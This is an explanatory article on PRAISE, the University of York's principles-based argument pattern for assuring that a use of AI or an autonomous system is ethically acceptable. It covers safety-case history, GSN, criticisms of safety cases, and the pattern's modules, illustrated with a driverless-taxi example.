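# PRAISE: the York argument pattern for assuring the ethics of AI and autonomous systems

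## Safety cases and the origin of PRAISE

PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance", is a reusable template for arguing that a particular use of an artificial intelligence (AI) or autonomous system is ethically acceptable. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas of the University of York in England devised it. A developer or operator might use it to justify deploying a system, and a regulator might use it to challenge that decision.

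Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, start from a gap in the existing tools. Public and private bodies published well over 80 sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, and engineers can now choose among many tools, including fairness metrics, privacy techniques, algorithmic audits and impact assessments. Most of this work treats each ethical aim as a separate requirement, but the aims interact. For example, a camera inside a driverless taxi may make passengers safer but also reduce their privacy. Passing separate safety and privacy tests does not settle whether the taxi service is acceptable in the city where it will run.

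The York researchers wanted a way to reason about that overall judgement for one system in one setting. They borrowed the argument's structure from safety engineering and based its content on four ethical principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for human autonomy and justice), supported by transparency. They warn against automating the reasoning or filling in the template mechanically, because the template is meant to organise human deliberation.

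### What a safety case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. If that property is acceptable safety, the argument is called a safety case. A widely quoted definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which sets the UK Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the 2007 version, in which the argument and evidence must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for flying a drone over farmland therefore doesn't show that the drone is safe over a football stadium.

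The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes a typical safety case as an argument that the risks have been identified, that suitable controls are in place, and that someone will keep checking whether the controls work.

A system can be acceptably safe and still carry some risk. British practice sorts risks into three bands, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a later edition of the same standard. An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following current codes and good practice is generally enough. For a risk in the middle band, the people responsible must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk is then "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An accountable person must decide whether to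 accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, in the years after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the 1950s, while Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965. In 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The public inquiry, chaired by Lord Cullen, led the offshore oil industry to formally adopt safety cases.

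The safety case brought a different style of regulation. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator specifies what equipment the operator must fit. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, gives an offshore example of a regulation on firefighting water that looked sensible but was counter-productive, because operators would have done much better to concentrate the available water where it mattered. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the outcome and the operator must show how its particular installation achieves it. The operator gains freedom but takes on the burden of proof, and the regulator has to judge an argument, which is harder than checking that equipment is installed. Hamilton recounts in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the Ministry of Defence made the same change in January 2005, when it stopped mandating specific processes in Issue 3 of Standard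 00-56.

### An argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Long arguments in prose are hard to follow, so in the 1990s researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links claims to the reasoning, context and evidence behind them. GSN has spread well beyond York, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

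In an invented example, a hospital wants to use a self-driving cart to move linen at night, and its engineers draw six elements.

| Element | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The cart is acceptably safe to use in the corridors of Ward 4 |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Night shift only; load of 50 kg at most; walking pace |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard the team has identified |
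| Collision sub-goal | Rectangle | The risk of the cart striking a person is tolerable |
| Fire sub-goal | Rectangle with a small diamond below | The risk of the cart blocking an escape route is tolerable |
| Solution | Circle | Report of 400 braking trials |

The diagram reads from the top down. A goal is a claim that needs support. The strategy explains why the two sub-goals together would establish the top goal, and a reviewer can challenge it by naming a hazard the team forgot. The context sets the conditions under which the claim holds, so the argument no longer covers the cart if the day shift borrows it. The diamond under the fire sub-goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning it has no support yet. In GSN, a "solution" is an item of evidence. Feakins and colleagues stress that it refers to data or results and makes no claim of its own. The claim that the trials show that the collision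 risk is tolerable therefore belongs in the sub-goal.

Suppose that every trial used an upright dummy, and that one night the cart runs into a patient who has fallen on the floor. Nothing in the trial report was false, but the collision sub-goal has lost its support, and so has the top goal. Support in an assurance case is defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn it, whereas no further fact can undo the conclusion of a mathematical proof if its premises are true. Porter and colleagues accept that this applies to PRAISE too, and quote a description of assurance cases as giving "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true".

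The idea goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 model of argument is the basis of GSN. Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor guide to how people argue in practice. He divided an ordinary argument into parts that include a claim, the data behind it, and a warrant that justifies the step from the data to the claim. In GSN, the goal corresponds roughly to the claim, the solution to the data, and the strategy to the warrant. Toulmin's model also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail. The basic GSN symbols have no equivalent, though researchers have since proposed extensions for recording counter-arguments.

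### Modules and patterns

A real safety case may have hundreds of elements, so engineers divide it into modules, each a self-contained part with its own main goal. An argument in one module can use a claim supported in another by including it as an "away goal". If the hospital already has a module on the cart's sensors, the engineers need not argue again that the cart detects obstacles two metres ahead. They include that claim in the corridor argument as an away goal, labelled with the module that supports it. When the supplier changes the sensors, the team reworks the sensor module and then checks any modules that rely on it. An away goal can be unsafe to rely on if the two modules assume different conditions. For example, the sensor module may assume dry floors, but the hospital's floors are wet when staff mop them at night.

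An argument pattern is a template with blanks. Its top goal might read "{system} is acceptably safe to use in {setting}", and a team instantiates the pattern by filling in the blanks with the facts, people and evidence of one real system. Safety engineers took the idea from software design patterns, which came from the work of the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern records a structure that has worked before, such as a standard way of arguing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so that other teams can reuse it.

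Habli and colleagues admit that there are very few reports of anyone reusing patterns in practice, especially between organisations, and they attribute this mainly to how few practitioners publish their experience. They also call the wider adoption of modular safety cases an open question. PRAISE is a modular pattern, so it depends on both techniques.

### Criticisms and replies

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod on a routine mission over Afghanistan caught fire in mid-air, killing all 14 service personnel on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He calls the loss "an accident waiting to happen", with deeper causes in organisation and management. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but the people who wrote it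 had missed the hazard. The review found that people had assumed an aircraft with about thirty years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, a failing since known as "paper safety".

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter "risk cases" instead. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the principles for them, including that they be succinct, home-grown and "document-lite". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The ministry did learn from the Nimrod example, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases (*MASSC*) draws on in a chapter on common pitfalls. Defenders of safety cases mainly reply that a safety case should grow with the design, from first sketches to decommissioning, and that writing one at the end to satisfy a regulator is a misuse of the method. This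 is a fair account of what the method's inventors intended, but it is less convincing as a defence of the method in practice, because a technique that organisations easily turn into paperwork has a weakness even if the textbook forbids it.

Another objection is confirmation bias. People who start from the claim that a system is acceptably safe tend to look for evidence in favour and stop when they have enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011, and Habli and colleagues consider it credible, though they dismiss some other criticisms as resting on false premises. The usual remedy is review by people who did not write the case. Reviewers can see which steps to challenge when the argument is explicit, but this helps only if someone with independence and time challenges them. A reviewer told to prove the linen cart dangerous would probably have thought of the fallen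 patient before the accident.

It is unclear whether safety cases make anything safer. Zotov says that the North Sea's recurrent major accidents ceased after the safety case regime came in. But this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changed offshore after Piper Alpha, and the safety case was only one of Cullen's 106 recommendations. Sujan (2016) notes that other studies had found little evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight.

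York's own researchers, Habli and colleagues, judge the evidence base for safety cases "poor". The main study they found relied on a literature review and interviews in which practitioners described their own work, and they call published accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. They also acknowledge that firms might plausibly improve safety more by spending the same money on following strict, detailed standards for their industry. In York's 2025 paper on the BIG argument, a template for whole AI safety cases, Habli, McDermid and their colleagues again concede that the evidence is thin.

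Habli and colleagues point out, however, that hardly any other safety activity has better evidence behind it. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. They propose watching engineers at work, setting out rival accounts of how safety cases change behaviour, including unflattering ones, and designing the few affordable studies that could distinguish between them. They rule out the hypothesis that safety cases have no effect, because even a useless one does harm by using money that would probably have gone to other safety work.

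The newest round of this dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda for them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that much of this work consists of testing a finished model and arguing that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because they pass tests. They think AI developers who argue only at the point of release risk repeating paper safety. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because safety cases make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues answer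 that a safety case built on risk assessment from the start would collect the evidence Greenblatt wants.

They also point out that AI researchers justify borrowing the safety case by its record in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers abandon those industries' methods. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the record is good. Habli, a co-author of this paper, had written six years earlier that nobody had properly shown this. The same doubt applies to PRAISE, which follows the established method more closely than the frontier AI work does and so shares that method's strengths and weaknesses.

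### From safety to ethics at York

The setting for PRAISE was the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a York programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. According to its *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), the programme had a five-year contract from January 2018, with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, and about £2 million from the university. In January 2021 York held a workshop on how to turn ethical principles into engineering practice.

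Porter, Habli and McDermid posted a first version of their answer in March 2022, giving the programme as their affiliation. Its title began "A Principle-based Ethical Assurance Argument". The revised preprint, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), adds Kaas as a fourth author, uses the acronym PRAISE and calls the work a pattern, which is the more accurate word for a template. The journal *AI and Ethics* received the manuscript on 20 December 2022, accepted it on 13 May 2023 and published it online that year. The issue containing it (pages 563 to 616) followed in 2024, so some citations give that year. York's safety researchers have since regrouped as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, whose BIG argument the University of York announced in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety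 argument to assure AI* (2025).

Other researchers had applied assurance cases to ethics before Porter and colleagues. Some had written separate patterns for single properties such as fairness or explainability, and others had tried to cover several in one argument. PRAISE takes the second approach, for the reason the taxi camera illustrates. Porter and colleagues expected the method to suit ethics because an explicit argument is easier to challenge, because one argument can combine evidence as different as a dataset audit and an impact assessment, and because people without specialist training can follow it. The last reason is optimistic for a large GSN diagram. Moving from safety to ethics also creates another difficulty. An accident sometimes exposes a bad safety case, as it did with the Nimrod, but a service that treats one group of people unfairly can run for years without any single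 event that forces its owners to reopen the argument.

Researchers also disagreed about who should design such arguments. In a top-down approach, experts fix the structure in advance, whereas in a bottom-up approach the people directly affected by the system help design the structure. Porter and colleagues call their approach a hybrid. They supply a detailed structure and intend the affected people to help instantiate it and check the result. These people's objections may change the pattern itself.

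## How the pattern records benefits, harms and limits on autonomy

The top goal of PRAISE, labelled HG1, is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and within its intended context. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imagined "robo-taxi" service, a fleet of driverless taxis in a city centre. They framed the claim around the system's use because that also covers its design. A well-engineered taxi can be used for a bad purpose, and passengers' good intentions do not make a taxi acceptable if its makers designed or built it unethically.

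Six items of context pin the claim down. The pattern supplies HC1 and HC6, and the team writes the other four.

| Label | What it states | Robo-taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Meaning of "ethically acceptable" | Affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the taxis |
| HC2 | Intended purpose | Carry passengers within a specified area |
| HC3 | Usage | Trips from the main railway station to places in an area five miles wide |
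| HC4 | The system | A vehicle that senses, interprets, decides and acts without a human driver |
| HC5 | Intended context | The local population, the usual flow of traffic and pedestrians, the limits of the area |
| HC6 | The ethical principles | Four main principles, supported by transparency |

These are the labels in the paper's diagrams, though its text at one point calls HC1 "TC4".

The justice module sits directly beneath HG1. Its goal is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risks and the tolerable limits on autonomy fall equitably across everyone affected. The modules on beneficence, non-maleficence and human autonomy each supply it with a supported claim and a matrix, a table showing which groups gain, bear risk or lose autonomy. A transparency module supports all the others, and a short argument beside HG1 defends the choice of principles. The diagram reads downwards from HG1,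 but a team would naturally start with the benefits, go on to harms and autonomy, and leave justice until last.

### The principles and their critics

The four main principles come from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Porter and colleagues adapt them as follows:

- Beneficence: the use of the system should benefit affected stakeholders.
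- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it should respect their capacity to live and act for their own reasons.
- Justice: benefits, risks and limits on autonomy should be equitable across them.

In PRAISE, respect for autonomy protects people from increasingly independent software, whereas in medicine it mainly protects patients from doctors who would overrule them for their own good.

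The pattern uses the four principles partly because they cover most of the longer list of values on which reviews of published AI guidelines had found broad agreement. For example, privacy and security come under non-maleficence, consent and dignity under autonomy, and sustainability under beneficence. The pattern also uses them because medical staff already do, which suggests that engineers without philosophical training could too.

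Transparency has only a supporting role because it can do harm as well as good. A developer can bury an awkward fact in paperwork or use information about people against them, and publishing some details would weaken security.

PRAISE leaves out responsibility, although many AI guidelines include it. The paper describes responsibility as a complex goal that needs other methods, particularly from law, and envisages a separate responsibility argument that could connect to PRAISE. Part of the funding came from a project on that subject. Keeping the two arguments separate is sensible, but until someone connects them, a team could complete every module without specifying who is responsible if a taxi hits a cyclist.

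The media scholar Luke Munn argued in 2022 that AI principles are meaningless because their terms are abstract and nobody explains how to settle conflicts between them, isolated because engineers ignore them at work, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues claimed "some immunity" from these criticisms in their preprint. In the journal version they are more careful, calling the criticisms "incisive" but adding that they "need not come to pass".

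The paper's reply to Munn is strongest on isolation. PRAISE uses the engineers' own notation and has room for the detailed work Munn prefers to principles, such as checking where training data came from. On meaninglessness, the paper defines its main terms and reserves a place in the justice module for trade-offs, but it leaves some important words open to interpretation, including "undue" in the autonomy module. On toothlessness, the reply is that ethical frameworks increasingly inform regulation, so companies will find them harder to ignore. That is a prediction about regulators, and the template itself cannot compel anyone to use it or to cancel a taxi service when the argument fails.

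An older objection comes from casuists, who hold that hard cases are unique and that people should judge them by comparison with clear-cut ones. On this view, relying on four principles overrides people's "proper feeling for the deeper demands of ethics". The phrase comes from "The tyranny of principles", a critique of ethics by principle by Toulmin, whose model of argument underlies GSN. Porter and colleagues reply that comparing cases can complement the four principles, that applying principles takes judgement anyway, and that a pattern is a starting point for thought. This is fair, since every PRAISE argument concerns one system in one place. But the pattern has no goal for comparing cases, such as a team's taxis and another city's driverless fleet, so a team that wants to reason this way must add that step.

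The PRAISE paper calls its principles a "promising" contribution. It does not claim that they are sufficient for ethical AI, or even necessary, and it accepts that other approaches could work.

### Who breaks the principles down

PRAISE sets in advance which modules an argument has and how they relate, whereas the method in *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) leaves both to the project team. The team reflects on which ethical goals matter for its system, acts on them, and justifies its claims with evidence, repeating the cycle from the first plans through to deployment. In the paper's example, a tool that sorts incoming hospital patients by their risk of getting worse, the team might treat explainability as part of fairness, treat fairness as part of explainability, give the two equal standing in one argument, or write two separate cases.

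Burr and Leslie accept that experts could design reusable patterns from the top down, but think patterns would have more "normative force and legitimacy" if they grew from the bottom up. Such patterns could come from finished cases that turn out to share a structure, or from organised discussions where stakeholders work one out together. They also use simpler diagrams than GSN, giving up some of GSN's range so that more people can take part.

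The two groups were on good terms. In the journal version, *Ethical assurance* (2023), Burr and Leslie thank Habli and Porter for comments on drafts, and Porter and colleagues thank Burr for the same.

Burr and Leslie are probably right about legitimacy, but their method is hard to start. Nobody can generalise from finished ethics cases until people have written some, and organised discussion takes time and depends on who turns up. Burr and Leslie accept that the method could strain small businesses and public bodies, and suggest doing less for low-risk projects.

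Under York's hybrid approach, affected people can have real influence on how a team fills in the template but little on its structure. They can say which benefits matter to them, name hazards the engineers missed, and help decide what the taxis should take into account. However, they start with a template in which somebody else has chosen the principles, put justice above the rest and divided autonomy into parts. Porter and colleagues do not say when an objection must change the pattern. By contrast, they describe a 2022 report by Burr and Powell on digital mental healthcare as a hybrid in which the people directly affected decide how to break down the principles.

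There are still good reasons for York's choice. A fixed structure makes it easier to compare cases, and it forces a team to consider harms that nobody raised at a consultation. But people must then fit their concerns to the template. Residents who object to a private company taking over public streets could enter this as a harm to society or as a limit on their autonomy, though neither is quite what they mean.

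Other methods have appeared since. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by York and Turing Institute researchers including Porter and Habli, offers a framework and an open-source tool for arguing that a system is fair at every stage of its life. Its example is software that predicts high blood pressure in people with diabetes. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from users' ethical requirements, derives detailed checks with a hazard analysis borrowed from safety engineering, and applies the result to a system that shortlists job applicants.

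### Benefits and harms

The goal of the beneficence module is that the taxis benefit identified groups, and the goal of the non-maleficence module is that they cause no unjustified harm to identified groups. A team follows nearly the same steps in both:

1. List the groups, and the specific benefits or hazards for each.
2. Classify each benefit or hazard by kind, such as financial, environmental, physical or psychological.
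3. Establish how likely it is, using evidence.
4. Establish how significant the benefit is to that group, or how severe the hazard is.
5. Monitor it for as long as the system is in use.
6. Enter it in the benefits matrix or the residual risk matrix.

If the expected benefit is cleaner air, the team lists residents as a group who may gain and classifies the benefit as environmental. It then needs evidence that low-carbon taxis will improve the air on these streets, and it asks residents how much that matters to them. The PRAISE paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". After the launch, someone must keep measuring air quality. If passengers are switching from electric trams rather than old diesel cars, the air may not improve, and the team will have to correct the matrix.

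A conventional safety case has no direct equivalent of the beneficence module, because a system can be acceptably safe without doing anyone much good. Porter and colleagues observe that many sets of AI principles include benefit to humanity, but that regulators do not seem to be turning this into rules.

The paper's taxi examples, arranged by group, give a rough idea of what the matrices would contain.

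| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Autonomy at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Yes |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, stress, biased detection, filming by the taxis' cameras | Yes |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | Yes |
| Workers who build and run the service | Economic benefits | Exploitation in the supply chain | Yes, if directly affected |
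| Developer and operator | Mainly profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage | No |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified | No |

If a group is left off the list, no later judgement will take it into account. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include the miners who dig up the minerals, the factory workers who make the chips, the people who label training images, and future generations. They don't settle the question, but warn that narrowing the list to keep the work manageable could become "wilful myopia".

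The harm module's goal depends on what counts as "unjustified", since exposing people to some risk can be justifiable, as when someone drives carefully to the shops. In PRAISE, a risk may be justified because it is small and unlikely, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding. But the last two reasons depend on the benefits matrix and on how benefits and risks are shared, which the team considers only in the justice module. The harm module can therefore show that the operator has controlled the hazards as far as possible, but it can't fully establish its goal until the rest of the argument is in place.

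This module also covers discrimination. Philosophers usually class discrimination as an injustice, because it is wrong for being unfair and some of it causes no harm. PRAISE puts it under harm because it is more practical to deal with there, and because discrimination is plausibly always a possible source of unjustified harm, even when no harm results.

Suppose the engineers trained the taxis' detection software on pictures that included few wheelchair users. If they treat this as a hazard, they can measure how often the software misses a wheelchair user, estimate how severe a collision would be, and keep checking once the taxis are on the road. This approach works less well for discrimination that does little measurable damage. If the taxis were slightly slower to collect passengers from one ethnic group, the severity might look trivial in the risk matrix, although most people would think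 it wrong. Addressing such a case depends on the justice module, which covers the remaining questions of fairness.

### Limits on autonomy

The autonomy module covers a subset of the people at risk of harm, called the autonomy risk-bearers. These are the people close enough to the taxis for the service to limit their control over their own choices and actions. The module's goal is that the taxis place no undue constraint on them, and it rests on five narrower goals:

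- AG5: the taxis do not unduly nudge or coerce people.
- AG6: they do not deceive or misinform people.
- AG7: they respond to features of the world that people would want them to respond to.
- AG8: people can give informed consent, with enough information and a real chance to agree or opt out.
- AG9: people can physically intervene, for example by stopping or avoiding a taxi that malfunctions.

AG7 is the least familiar. In the paper's example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, but a routing program that considers only distance and empty seats would stop for them. While the service is still a concept, the team must ask the people affected what matters to them. Their answers may conflict, since the stag party also wants to get home. The paper leaves such conflicts for later work.

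To meet AG9, people need a stop button and the time, knowledge and skill to use it. According to the paper, the taxi should stop safely by itself where manual control is impossible, and this may be better than suddenly handing control to passengers. Those passengers could become "moral crumple zones", meaning people who take the blame for something they could barely control. An automatic stop is good safety engineering, but it does little for passengers' autonomy because it gives them no more control over the taxi.

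AG8 raises a harder problem, because a passenger can read the terms and take a bus instead, but a pedestrian who lives beside the station can't avoid the taxis. Porter and colleagues write that "it seems acceptable" for trusted and trustworthy regulators to consent on people's behalf where getting their own consent isn't feasible.

Whether that works depends on what consent is for. Consent partly serves to protect people, because someone who understands a risk can refuse it if it isn't worth taking. A competent regulator can protect pedestrians at least as well as most of them could protect themselves, since it can demand test results and set conditions. But consent also leaves the decision with the person, who may refuse for private reasons, or agree and later change their mind. A regulator's approval applies equally to people who would have refused, so it doesn't leave the decision with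 them.

A regulator's approval is better described as authorisation than as consent. Authorisation can be legitimate, since few people think every driver wrongs the pedestrians who never individually consented to ordinary cars. But authorisation needs different evidence from consent, such as public consultation and a way to complain or appeal. If a licence counts as consent, any operator with a licence has met AG8 for pedestrians, and the goal adds nothing to the law. A team could avoid this by recording in the autonomy matrix which groups consented and which had the decision made for them.

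### Transparency

Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Machine transparency concerns the system itself, including its parts, its training data and the reasons for its outputs. For example, a taxi driving into fog might alert a remote operator that its sensors are working less well and that it will make an emergency stop unless a human takes over. Assurance transparency concerns the human decisions behind the system. If the taxis repeatedly fail to hand over control at one junction, investigators may need to know who changed the training data and why. The two kinds can overlap, as they do here, since the investigation covers both the machine's training data and its makers' decision to change them.

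For both kinds, the authors take their standard from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described four maxims that people follow in cooperative conversation:

- Quantity: give the right amount of information.
- Quality: be truthful.
- Relevance: keep to what matters.
- Manner: communicate so that the other person can understand.

The maxims are a useful test because they rule out too much information as well as too little. A developer who gives the council 9,000 pages of sensor logs has been truthful but has failed on quantity, relevance and probably manner. But Grice was describing people with a shared purpose, which a developer seeking approval and a resident trying to block it do not have. The developer may gain by staying quiet, so although an honest developer can use the maxims as a guide, someone else still has to check for dishonesty. The right amount of information also varies with the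 reader, since an accident investigator needs far more than a passenger. The paper leaves for future work how to allow for differences in people's background knowledge and whether riskier systems should meet a higher standard of transparency.

### What has no agreed measure

The PRAISE paper identifies measurement as the pattern's main practical limitation. Engineers can count collisions and economists can put a value on a cheaper fare, but there is no agreed way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy, discriminatory bias or economic exclusion in a form that would fit the risk matrix. The same is true of non-financial benefits, limits on autonomy and the "right amount" of information.

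There is also no agreed point at which such harms become intolerable. British safety practice sorts risks into three bands, but nobody has drawn equivalent bands for privacy harms such as being filmed on the way to work. A team may therefore have to weigh an injury rate against a phrase such as "moderate loss of privacy". The likely danger is that the number will dominate the discussion because it looks more solid.

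Porter and colleagues answer that a team can record its uncertainty in the matrices and account for it when judging the overall distribution. This is honest, and better than inventing a score. People also make sensible decisions about privacy and stress without measuring them in units, and consultation can at least show which losses a group minds most.

Monitoring is harder, because the team must be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. The PRAISE paper predicts that teams will often lack figures from before the system arrived. If nobody asked pedestrians how anxious they felt before the taxis came, a survey a year later will have no baseline. Indirect signs can also mislead. A fall in complaints about the taxis' cameras might mean that residents feel less watched, or that they have given up complaining.

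## How the justice argument decides whether use is acceptable

The whole PRAISE argument depends on what "ethically acceptable" means. Porter and colleagues define a use as ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject deployment in the intended setting. A use can meet this standard even if some people object, because their reasons may not be good enough. For example, a rival firm might oppose the robo-taxis only because it wants their customers, which is no reason for anyone else to stop the service. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a use is acceptable, because residents who haven't heard about the taxis' cameras can't complain about them.

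The standard comes from social contract theory, which justifies social arrangements by asking what rational people of equal moral status would agree to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a taxi driver would avoid principles that ruin taxi drivers. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), lets people know who they are but assumes that each wants principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, build this assumption into their definition of a reasonable objection, which excludes objections from a stakeholder who seeks only private advantage.

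PRAISE follows Scanlon. Porter and colleagues accept that both approaches rely on a fiction, but think people in a meeting can more easily work towards a shared aim of ethical acceptability than act as if they had forgotten who they are. This is a sensible practical choice, because a chair can ask the operator's representative for a reason that a driver could accept, but cannot check whether the representative is ignoring the operator's profits. Kaas and colleagues say that later versions of the pattern may change this choice.

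PRAISE also alters Scanlon's theory. Scanlon tests general principles by individuals' objections to them, whereas PRAISE tests one decision about one system, mostly by its effects on groups.

### The steps of the argument

The module's main goal, JG1, is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among all affected stakeholders. An equitable distribution takes account of existing injustices and differences between groups and treats people fairly in light of them, so it need not be equal.

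Two strategies support JG1. Under JA1, the team considers benefit, harm and autonomy separately, importing the main claims of those three modules as away goals. Under JA2, the team puts the three matrices side by side and considers the effects together. JA2 leads to sub-goal JG2, which repeats JG1 almost word for word, so the substantive support comes from the three goals beneath JG2.

JG3 is that the team has removed ethically problematic combinations of roles. It sets three conditions:

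- No group bears only risk.
- No group that bears risk and receives only minimal benefit goes uncompensated.
- No one who bears risk has their autonomy unduly constrained.

If the team cannot meet these conditions by changing the system, its surroundings or its use, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would not be acceptable.

PRAISE adapts this step from Sven Ove Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). Hansson sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and one person can hold several roles. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of roles. PRAISE keeps the first two roles but replaces the decision-maker with the autonomy risk-bearer.

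JG4 is that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A service may help passengers overall but be useless to disabled people who cannot get into the vehicles, or leave poorer residents travelling further to find affordable transport.

Under JG5, a multidisciplinary team and the affected stakeholders, or representatives they trust, agree on the distribution that remains. They use reflective equilibrium, moving between particular judgements, principles and facts and adjusting each until they fit together. Rawls used it to work out principles of justice, but here the group uses it to settle the trade-offs for one system. The principles can include more than the four in the pattern, and the facts include technical, financial and legal ones. An independent party, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on what the participants could justify to everyone affected.

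### A worked example

Suppose a team estimates the yearly effects of the robo-taxis on three groups. The figures are invented, and every effect is in pounds only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Gain per person | Loss per person | Limit on autonomy | Net effect | Net effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 passengers | £300 | £20 | Slight; they can travel another way | +£280 | +£130 |
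| 100,000 pedestrians | £15 | £10 | They cannot avoid the taxis | +£5 | +£15 |
| 400 taxi drivers | £0 | £12,000 | They lose their chosen work | −£12,000 | +£500 |

Before any adjustment, passengers gain £11.2 million in total, pedestrians gain £0.5 million and drivers lose £4.8 million. The city is £6.9 million better off, so the service would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

It fails JG3 because the drivers bear a heavy loss and gain nothing. They would still be owed compensation under the second condition even though, as the operator might reply, they are also pedestrians and enjoy the same safer streets, because that benefit is minimal compared with losing their livelihood. The pedestrians are arguably owed compensation too, since £15 a year is a small return for a risk they cannot avoid.

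To fix this, the operator adds a surcharge averaging £150 a year per passenger, which raises £6 million if nobody stops using the taxis. It spends £5 million on retraining and income support for the drivers (£12,500 each) and the other £1 million on safer crossings, worth £10 a year to each pedestrian. The final column shows the result. The city's total gain is still £6.9 million, because the adjustment only moves benefits from one group to another. JG3 can distinguish the two versions even though their cost-benefit totals are the same.

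The repair creates a problem at JG4 because a flat surcharge takes a larger share of a poor passenger's income. Some people may also do badly even if their group's average looks good. If 2,000 wheelchair users cannot board the new taxis, and the old ones with ramps disappear, the service has widened an existing gap in access. The team might lower the surcharge for people on low incomes and require ramps on part of the fleet.

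At JG5, a 61-year-old driver might object that no employer will hire a newly retrained man of his age. This judgement about a particular case conflicts with the team's principle that compensation should leave people no worse off, unless the facts about local jobs show that he is wrong. If they do not, the group could phase the taxis in over five years so that drivers near retirement can keep working, then check whether passengers and the council could still accept the plan.

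Porter and colleagues' illustration is less detailed, but its adjustments are similar. Agreement might depend on compensation for drivers, privacy guarantees, and a promise by the council to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard.

### Rights, process and risk

Several parts of this reasoning are open to challenge. The objections below are independent analysis, except where a named author makes them.

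Someone may still reasonably object to a system's use even when its benefits and risks are distributed equitably. A resident might agree that they are fairly shared, yet object that the council approved the taxis in secret, or that the police can search the taxis' footage without a warrant. Paying the resident more would not resolve either complaint, since the first is about process and the second is about a right.

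Hansson's method accommodates such complaints better. Its last step analyses rights and power, and it records who makes the decision. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) note in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* that Hansson's approach also considers whether people accept a risk and how far they can influence it. PRAISE drops the decision-maker's role, so it loses a simple way to record that the operator both decides and profits, while pedestrians bear risk without deciding.

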